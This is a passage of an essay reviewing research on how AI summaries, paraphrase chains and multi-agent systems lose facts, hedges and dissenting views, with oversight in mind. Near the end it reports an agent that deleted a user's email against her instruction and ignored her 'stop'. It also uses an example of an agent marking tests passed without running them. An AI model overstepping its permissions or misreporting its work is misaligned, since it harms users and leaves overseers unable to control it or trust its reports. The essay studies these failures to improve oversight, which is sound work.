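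Belem and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the difference: the X-ray sentences have more doubt to lose. They contain 4.84 words or phrases of uncertainty per 100 words, while the scientific findings contain 1.54. This may also explain why Ghafouri and Ferrara saw changes in both directions. If models tend toward a middling level of confidence, sentences that start below that level would become more confident. Much of what safety staff write about a possible incident is as tentative as a radiologist's report, so it would probably become more confident too.

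### Stronger models and longer documents

Most of the models in these chains are small, and several are years old. The best evidence on stronger models comes from a chain of edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real working documents from 52 fields. The documents, which included accounting ledgers, subtitles and recipes, were each a few thousand tokens long. Each editing task was paired with one that reversed it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and scored the result with programs written for each kind of document. The program for recipes, for example, would penalize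 a change from 200 grams of butter to 800 grams, but not a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

The table gives the average score, out of 100, for five of the models. The last column is calculated on the assumption that every round trip did as much proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at the first trip's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
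| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

The three strongest models lost a quarter of the content on average. The loss slowed over time for all five models. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, lost about 20 points in its first ten edits and 6 in the next ten. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro lost no content between the last two measurements. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a test of only one round trip would have missed most of the difference.

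The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the returned document marked them. Results varied widely by field. 17 of the 19 models returned Python files essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. When four of the models were given tools to open files and run code, their final scores were 6 points lower on average, though Laban and colleagues used a basic harness and a better one might produce better results.

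The tasks were demanding edits, so the figures do not carry over to a chain of paraphrases. The results do show that a model can damage content it has no reason to change, and that the strongest models available in early 2026 still did so often enough to matter over 20 steps. No one appears to have published a chain of paraphrases or summaries run on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest experiment is Liu's note-passing game with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though its players also added their own observations.

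### Why some chains level off and others keep losing

Mohamed and colleagues found that facts were still disappearing after 100 rephrasings, while Wang and colleagues found that meaning held nearly steady from the second paraphrase to the fifteenth. Randomness explains part of the difference. In a separate test, Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news texts into French and back at five temperatures. At a temperature of almost zero, the share of supported statements dipped in the first two rounds and then held. At 1.0, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. Only the temperature varied, so it determined whether the chain leveled off. Wang and colleagues used a moderate temperature of 0.6, but keeping only the likeliest of ten candidates removed much of the randomness.

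The length of the chain also matters, because a slow loss is hard to see in a short chain. At the rate Mohamed and colleagues report for Llama and French, the score would fall by only 0.06 in 15 rounds. The two groups also used different measures. A single wrong figure lowers a count of supported statements but hardly affects the similarity of two whole paragraphs.

A chain of rewrites can stop losing viewpoints while its wording keeps changing. Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model rewrite a text on data privacy a hundred times, starting from a version that set out three points of view. Most of that content was gone within about 20 steps, and the average number of views still present settled at about 0.9. Terms such as "framework" and "key principles" kept becoming more common until the last step, as the model gradually turned a disagreement between people into a list of considerations.

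A chain of rewrites can also level off because little information is left to lose, as with the documents that went through four languages. If an overseer compares the last two versions of a report and finds them alike, that shows only that the rewriter is now consistent. The overseer would have to check the report against the original to find out whether it is accurate.

### What slows the loss

Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts on 30 news texts and found that more of the facts survived with each stricter prompt. The simplest prompt only named the two languages. The one they used in their main experiments also asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest told it not to add, omit or modify any detail.

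Belem and colleagues tried a similar way to preserve uncertainty, but over a single rewrite. They told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and leave the level of certainty unchanged. With all three instructions, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent in paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent in news stories. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, which removes the bias across a large collection of reports. It helps less when an overseer has only one report to judge, because certainty still changed in about four in ten findings.

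The test with French showed that a lower temperature protects facts in translation, but it seems to make models worse at preserving doubt. When Belem and colleagues had the models always choose the likeliest next token, changes in certainty became 9 to 20 percent more common after one pass, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. This fits the theoretical result that always choosing the likeliest option can turn a slight preference into a strong one. No study has shown that a single temperature setting protects both facts and hedges.

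*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repair their own answers to multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning by revising them repeatedly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received each question again with their previous answer, which they could keep or change, for up to five passes. Revisions after the first added almost nothing to their accuracy. GPT-5.2, which had only one chance to revise, went from 84.2 percent correct to 83.1. People who followed the same procedure improved from 83 to 88 percent on average.

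On a second task, guessing a film's rating from a review, all five main models did worse after revising. Part of the decline came from a prompt that asked whether they agreed with the earlier answer, and a more neutral prompt reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. On the mathematical questions, Tao and colleagues also found that each model's second explanation moved closer to what that model typically wrote when it had not seen its first attempt. Revision of this kind pulls an answer toward the model's habits, much as a chain of rewrites does, even though the model can see the original question throughout.

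When Tao and colleagues told the models only whether their first answer was right or wrong, all five became more accurate than when they revised unaided, and GPT-4o rose from 80 percent correct to 87. Much of the benefit, especially for the weaker models, came from not changing right answers to wrong ones. A model that checks a summary against its source has more to go on than these models had, because the source contains what the summary is supposed to keep, while a question does not contain its answer. Access to the full record helped the writers in Liu's game in the same way.

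## Rare terms and hedges lost in a single rewrite

A summary that goes straight from a model to an overseer has been rewritten only once, so a single rewrite can do much of the harm that matters in practice. Studies of single rewrites have used larger samples than the chain experiments, and some include human writers for comparison. Most use scientific text, whose authors usually state the limits of their claims explicitly enough for researchers to check which limits remain after the rewrite.

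### How summaries broaden a finding

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Those texts were 100 abstracts from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, 100 abstracts from general and behavioral science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length clinical articles. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to the newest, including ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were tested in March 2025.

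A summary can claim more than its source by dropping the words that limit a result to certain people, leaving a "generic" such as "parental warmth is protective." It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one trial reads as a general fact. It can also turn a description into advice, as when a finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes a recommendation to use it. Two coders marked a text as generalized if any of its conclusions took one of these forms. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. The standard was what the source had concluded, so the coders did not judge whether the evidence justified a broad conclusion.

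Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
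| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction to be accurate made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

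They also report that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. That is convincing for Claude 2, which scored 19 with the plain request. It is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 40, twice the originals' score, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

Nearly all the broadening of abstracts happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the other journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion, so the models had little room to add one. Among GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those abstracts, 91 had one. The risk of broadening is therefore greatest when the original was carefully worded, which is also when an overseer can lose the most information.

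Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Because this ratio compares odds, the models generalized less than 4.85 times as often. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, for example, 76 percent of the models' would have.

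Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely token makes claims sound more certain, so a low temperature may help preserve a claim's scope while weakening its hedges.

### One sentence, qualifier by qualifier

One of the medical abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares the abstract's concluding sentence with the claim in LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote them.

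| In the abstract | In the summary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "youths with type 2 diabetes" | the same words | Kept |
| "improving glycaemic control" | the same words | Kept |
| "superior to placebo" | "effective" | Weakened: the comparison is gone |
| "was" | "is" | Weakened: a past result becomes a general truth |
| "once-weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg" | nothing | Dropped |
| "through 26 weeks" | nothing | Dropped |
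| "with or without metformin or basal insulin" | nothing | Dropped |
| "without an effect on BMI" | nothing | Dropped |
| nothing | "safe" | Added |

Because the summary omits the result on BMI, a doctor who reads only the summary might prescribe dulaglutide to a young patient partly because its class of drugs is known for causing weight loss. Nothing in the original sentence supports the word "safe", although the abstract may have covered side effects elsewhere.

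The model's claim is 18 words long. Another sentence of 18 words could have kept more of the limits:

> Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide beat placebo on glycaemic control in youths with type 2 diabetes, without changing BMI.

The words lost from the original sentence all limited how far the result applied. The sentence contained no "may" or "suggests," so a program that counted expressions of doubt would have found nothing missing. Studies of certainty therefore measure a different loss from studies of scope, and a rewrite that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

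### Stated certainty in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on the models of 2026, but other researchers have tested newer models for related errors. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite 397 scientific findings once, as if for *The New York Times*, and used a judge model to score the changes in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75 percent of the findings, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56 percent. Size made little difference for GPT-5.4, where the smallest version changed 44 percent and the full version 46 percent. It also made little difference when Claude models paraphrased X-ray reports, where the smallest model changed the certainty of 29 percent of sentences and the largest 27 percent.

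The full GPT-5.4 made 31 percent of the findings less certain and 15 percent more certain. But four of the five main models, all except the smallest GPT-5.4, raised the certainty of between half and three-quarters of the most tentative scientific findings and lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident ones.

Even people find certainty hard to judge. When 129 people compared pairs of texts for certainty, they agreed only weakly, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model matched the average opinion better than a typical participant did. Its judgments should therefore be more reliable for the overall direction of change than for any one sentence.

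The shares were smaller when models rewrote whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims that Belem and colleagues could match to the source, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. These percentages exclude claims with no counterpart in the rewrite, including any tentative findings that a model deleted. Belem and colleagues also had only limited evidence that their scoring method works on whole documents.

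The cause is unclear. Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful relationship between what the models believed and which claims became more certain. This is evidence against the idea, which the theory of iterated learning might suggest, that models shift claims toward what they already believe. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople and experts did, so models may instead broaden claims because they find broad claims more credible than people do.

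The strongest models in this group of studies wrote reports from many sources, which is harder than rewriting one text. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven research agents. One model then searched the cited documents for support for each conclusion, and another searched for evidence against it or limits on it. A judge model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

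On the largest set of questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. One report included the claim that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but the cited evidence shows only that it reduces the problem. A human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The large gaps between systems are harder to explain as judging error.

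Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which may omit limits stated further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 29 to 12 percent for Luna. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much.

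These results suggest that the failure of Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt may be less general than it seemed. Their prompt only told models what to avoid, while the later instructions told models what to preserve. That difference can't fully explain the results, because a similar instruction not to add unsupported content also modestly reduced the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured. The studies also used different models and measures.

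### Names, numbers and rare words

The largest count of lost details comes from research on software that detects AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each model first turned an abstract into bullet points and then expanded them into a new abstract of up to 250 words. Each rewrite therefore took two passes, but the researchers scored only the final abstract.

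Depending on the model, the rewrites kept an average of 75 to 90 percent of the numbers and 70 to 87 percent of the capitalized names and terms. These averages are somewhat inflated because an abstract with no numbers counted as having kept them all, and about a third of the abstracts had none. For each category, excluding abstracts that had no such items lowers the range to roughly 63 to 86 percent for numbers and 66 to 85 percent for names and terms. However, the count required exact matches, so changing 0.37 to 37% counted as losing a number even though no information was lost.

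Sixty-four percent of the rewrites were longer than the originals, so lack of space cannot explain most of the loss. The bullet points may have left out details that the second step could not restore. Newer models did not consistently preserve more detail. GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the smallest share of names and terms, while Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released two months later, kept the largest share of numbers.

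Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites, by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with the original abstracts. Both noticed missing details. One rewrite dropped the name of a laboratory method, "amino acid-coded mass tagging." One of the two readers also noticed missing hedges, such as "weakly" before a reported increase. Another rewrite added a titration procedure that was not in the original. The usual measure of similarity in meaning doesn't clearly show these changes. It averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 for every model, compared with 0.11 for pairs of unrelated abstracts.

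Evidence on ordinary vocabulary appears mixed. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, had Llama 3 8B rewrite eight large collections of text, from forum posts to scientific papers. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency and fitted a line to measure how steeply frequency fell after the 2,000 most common words. It fell more steeply in the model's version of all eight collections, which means the rare vocabulary was less varied. Based on the fitted lines, the 20,000th most common word was about 1/45 as frequent as the 2,000th in the original forum posts and 1/71 as frequent in the rewritten ones. The change was smaller for scientific papers, from 1/53 to 1/62.

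Yet the average word in the rewrites was typically more specific, meaning it appeared in fewer documents. Other research also finds that models favor less common words. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that when models polished abstracts, they consistently made the vocabulary more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds that formal and specialized words are becoming more common in scientific writing while general expressions are becoming less common, and attributes the change in style to the use of models. Verbs that have become more common include "utilize" and "ensure."

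These findings are compatible if models avoid both the plainest words and the rarest ones. A model could change "use" to "utilize" and "escrow replica" to "backup database" in the same sentence. The vocabulary would look more sophisticated, but the overseer would not learn which database was involved. The vocabulary tests do not show how often this happens, because they measure whole collections of text and do not track particular terms.

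Human editors change much less than models do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised themselves after feedback from an expert. Three models revised the same first drafts with the same feedback. On a scale from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no words in common), most of the students' revisions differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. A Claude Haiku model's general revisions averaged 0.48, and GPT-5-mini's differed even more.

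One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. The expert's feedback may have encouraged some changes in the essays, but it can hardly explain this one.

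### Human writers and empty hedges

People lose qualifiers too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that news and other media inflate about 30 percent of scientific findings. Their own judge detected a change in certainty in 24 percent of the human-written news versions of their 397 findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five main models. The comparison is imperfect, because the journalists had other information and were not trying to preserve one sentence. The *Journal Watch* experts also did better than the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but without a model, many organizations would rely on a hurried colleague or have no summary at all. Acharjee and colleagues found that people invented more than models did in chains of short summaries.

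Authors can write "may" out of habit or politeness, and removing it then loses no information. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) criticizes existing research for not distinguishing performed hesitancy from real expressions of uncertainty. A rewrite can also add a hedge while dropping the limits that matter. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample reported that patients who took aspirin after joint surgery had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective, but left out the 90 days and the fact that all the patients had osteoarthritis.

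Hedging every claim would also hurt oversight, because a confirmed failure would read like a suspicion. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test with 96 takeaways from 16 sets of papers, found that an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence made models systematically too cautious. A rewrite needs to preserve differences in confidence between claims, which it can't do if it hedges all of them or none.

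### What one pass leaves unknown

As the hedge example showed, we can't predict how much later passes will remove from the loss in one pass. Peters and Chin-Yee's measure would also miss much of the later damage. It counts a summary as generalized once the summary contains one broad conclusion, so the score would not change if a second rewrite broadened three more. Of the 100 medical summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B, 89 already counted as generalized.

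The results of a single rewrite can be misleading about which texts need protection. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, one paraphrase changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of scientific findings but only 24 to 38 percent of sentences from X-ray reports. With repeated paraphrasing, however, it was the X-ray sentences that kept growing more certain.

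## Minority views and dissenting reasoning in AI summaries

A one-page summary of 300 comments is more likely to include points that many commenters repeat than views that only a few hold. In the invented incident report, the fourth reviewer's suspicion was the view at risk of being lost. Researchers have tested how well models preserve minority views in summaries of public opinion and in systems that merge the answers of several models.

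### How well summaries cover unusual opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions written by people in the United States. A separate group of 300 people answered each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether current tariffs would help or harm the country, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the writer's life. Eighteen models then summarized sets of 10 to 300 opinions.

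Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5, including on how well it represented their opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score every summary against every opinion it was meant to cover. The scores below come from this model and range from 0 to 1.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, a program sorted opinions by stance or topic and picked the 10 percent in each set least like their neighbors in meaning. On tariffs, the program therefore found unusual reasons rather than unpopular conclusions. For example, one person welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about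 race.

Of all the opinions in either group, fewer than 10 percent were in both. People who thought they were in a minority often held fairly common views and expressed them with doubt, while people with rare reasons typically did not realize how rare those reasons were.

Summaries represented people who described themselves as a minority, and people with unusual opinions, less well than everyone else. For self-described minorities, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For unusual opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions averaged 0.036, and it was roughly that size for every model. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was no more than 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

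The gap is consistent but small. Given how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and 0.08 is about 0.6. An average can't show whether summaries covered all unusual opinions slightly less well or left a few out completely, and complete omissions would matter much more to an overseer. The trained judge may itself give low scores to opinions that have few close matches in its training data.

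Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off. An opinion's position in the list had no consistent effect when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions, although the paper's introduction mentions "order bias." Moving dissenting comments to the top is therefore unlikely to protect them.

### Using a second model to check the summary

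A company that can't read every comment might ask another model whether the summary covers them. To test such checks, the researchers gave general-purpose models the same rating task as the human participants. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, which accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20 across the measures, while the trained judge averaged 0.48.

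These figures probably understate how well a model can check summaries. Only one person rated each item, and personal taste varies, so even an excellent judge would score well below 1. Predicting how well represented a stranger will feel is also harder than checking whether a summary mentions a particular fault. But a model can only check for a particular fault if someone has named it. Judging whether a summary is representative overall requires the kind of judgment these models did badly on, so a good score on that question is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

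### What a majority vote discards

Reasoning can be lost in the same way when developers have several models work on one question and then merge the results. The simplest method, a majority vote, counts conclusions and discards the reasons by design. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 test questions, debate them for two rounds and vote. The vote split two to one on 686 questions. The lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, so voting rejected a correct answer on about one in ten of all the questions.

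A vote preserves the count, so an overseer can at least see from a two-to-one split where to look, but the debate logs contained more information. He and colleagues trained a small statistical program on features such as whether the dissenter had kept its position and brought in new arguments. GPT-4o supplied some of the features by rating the arguments. When the program overturned a majority, it was right about 81 percent of the time, counting only the cases where one side had the correct answer. Having a language model read the logs and decide for itself produced worse overall results than keeping the majority answers.

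Models may judge disagreements better if they compare the arguments at the point where they diverge. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems on which only a minority of agents had the right answer, so voting would always fail. A model that judged the complete solutions recovered the right answer in 7 percent of these cases on a set of school problems and 73 percent on a set of competition problems. Yang and colleagues' system, which found the steps where the solutions diverged and had a model compare the reasoning there, recovered 65 percent on the school problems and 82 percent on the competition problems. The agents were small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones. But the result suggests that a useful summary of a disagreement should include the step on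 which the two sides differ, as well as their conclusions.

### Dissent that disappears during discussion

In many systems, agents read one another's answers before giving a final answer, which can remove dissent before anyone writes a summary. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds where each saw the others' verdicts and parts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent.

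Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. An overseer who reviewed only split votes would have seen two-thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterward. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers thought the code was right.

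Much of this convergence did not depend on the other judges. When Shu asked each model to reconsider its verdict without seeing the others, unanimity rose about 80 percent as much as it did in the full discussion. This may be partly because revision pulls a model toward its usual answer, as Tao and colleagues found. For an overseer, the first, independent verdicts are therefore the ones to keep.

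Shu could follow only 291 of the 600 pieces of code through every round, because some judges, mainly one model, gave answers that the software couldn't read. The missing cases were more contested than the rest, so the results come from the easier ones. Most of the judges were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini.

A written record can overstate agreement even if it is complete. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested agents whose scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and examined the agents' internal activity as they replied. In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the fact their original answer depended on. A summary of the discussion could not include that disagreement, because the agents never wrote it down.

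Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, give a condition for when discussion can correct a wrong majority. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, γ the net rate at which they correct themselves toward the right answer, and a the rate at which they internalize an answer they have only stated. In this model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if

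c < γ/(γ + a).

If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, both invented rates, the limit is 0.4, so discussion cannot recover the right answer when agents withhold dissent at least 40 percent of the time. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful. Agents in a minority do not always yield. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that they kept a correct answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one.

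### When a model merges the arguments

Summarizing what several agents said doesn't require leaving out the minority's argument, so a summary that omits it has failed. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 runs of systems that combine the views of agents playing medical specialists. In 5.11 percent of the runs, an agent in the minority had the correct answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one of these runs, an agent in the minority correctly identified enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the synthesis followed the two votes for normal ventricles.

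That percentage covers all runs, including those where the agents agreed or the minority was wrong. Among runs with a correct minority view, the share that lost it must be higher. The rate was below 4 percent when systems combined the views in the first round, and 17 to 19 percent in the second and third. Cases that need more rounds are probably harder, so the rise does not show that repeated merging causes the loss. The auditing was also done by a model, and medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 cases it had flagged across ten kinds of failure.

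Agreement on an answer can hide disagreement about the reasons. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor reading the result would see three opinions supporting one conclusion, even though at least one relied on a wrong rule.

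In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had models summarize film reviews. Critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect of about 40 percent of the films. GPT-5 and a mid-sized Qwen model did reasonably well when they merged the reviews as they wrote, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Results were steadier when a separate step recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, a fixed formula combined the verdicts, and the model only put the result into words. However, this method records only whether a critic liked an aspect such as the pacing, so the critic's reasons are lost before the model writes the summary.

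Another approach is to let dissenters correct the draft. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model drafted statements for groups and revised them after members criticized them. The revised statements included the minority's objections, although support still tended to grow more for majority positions.

### One hundred comments and one serious fault

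Suppose 100 employees comment on a trial of a coding agent. Fifty-eight say it saves time, 21 say it is slow on large projects, and 15 say it costs too much. The other six report that the agent marked tests as passed without running them.

A proportional summary gives each view space according to how many people hold it. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) states the principle that x people out of n should control x/n of the summary's length. A group can therefore claim a statement of c words in a summary of B words if it has at least c × n/B members. The table applies this rule to the six employees.

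| Length of summary | Words for the six | A sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 12 | "Six report that it marked tests as passed without having run them." |
| 100 words | 6 | "Six report problems with its tests." |
| 50 words | 3 | "Some test problems." |

A 200-word summary has just enough room to describe the fault. A summary of 100 words makes it sound like an ordinary bug, and the overseer can't tell from it that the agent misreported its own work. The full sentence would need 24 supporters to be included in a 50-word summary.

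The alternative is to give each distinct reason a line, with a count:

> Saves time (58 comments). Slow on large projects (21). Costs too much (15). Marked tests as passed without having run them (6).

This takes 22 words and states the fault in full.

The case for giving views space in proportion to their support is that space affects how common a view seems. Boehmer and colleagues argue that if nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, a summary giving both equal space could be "highly misleading." If a public body's summary of residents' views gave every complaint equal space, a few people with many different complaints would get more space than a large majority with one. Frequency also matters to overseers, because a fault that 60 people encountered may need a faster response than one that six people encountered.

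Counts answer much of this objection, but they depend on the model sorting the comments correctly. Writing about the same fault, one employee may say that the tests "went green instantly," and another that the build broke after the agent had reported success. If the model treats the six comments as six different reasons, each looks like an isolated complaint. If it files them under "unreliable" with reports of crashes, the summary no longer shows the fault. Many rare comments, such as the DeliberationBank opinion from someone who uses AI to help make kombucha, don't matter for oversight, so a list that includes them all can become too long to read.

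Still, an overseer looking for faults needs more than a count of how many people reported each one. The other 94 employees did not mention the tests, but most of them may never have checked whether the tests ran, so their silence is only weak evidence against the six. The number of people who report a fault depends heavily on how easy it is to notice, but the damage it does may not. If checking the logs takes an hour and missing the fault would lead to 200 hours of repairs, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is right exceeds 1 in 200.

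*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) proposes combining reviewers' reports by giving more weight to comments that seem reliable, but concedes that this could still underemphasize a dissenting reviewer who has found an important flaw.

The choice of standard also affects which system looks best. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had five models compare summaries of customer opinion. A method designed to match the proportions of opinion beat one designed for variety by 8 percentage points when the instructions rewarded accurate proportions, but the two were about equal when the instructions rewarded covering every viewpoint. An overseer can therefore learn little from a high fairness score without knowing how fairness was defined.

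Both kinds of summary also depend on the model reading all 100 comments. The systems that Thakur and colleagues studied first select a small set, often 20 or fewer, and summarize only those. If a system picked 20 of the 100 comments at random, it would have a 25 percent chance of missing all six reports. If it picked five, the chance would be 73 percent. Selecting comments in proportion to opinion would not reliably help, because the six reports' share would be about one comment in a set of 20 and less than a third of a comment in a set of five. An overseer looking for faults needs a model to search every comment for them before any are selected.

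## Agents that summarize their own history and lose their instructions

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, began deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. Yue described what happened in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. During compaction, she wrote, the agent lost her original instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on.

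Her explanation is plausible, but nobody else has confirmed it. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not verify what happened and suggests the agent may have gone back to its instructions from the test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after she wrote "Stop don't do anything," because by her account she sent that message after the compaction.

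When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," as Landymore reported in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. This is weak evidence against her explanation because her question mentioned the instruction, and a model can say it remembers something it has only just read.

### The incident repeated as an experiment

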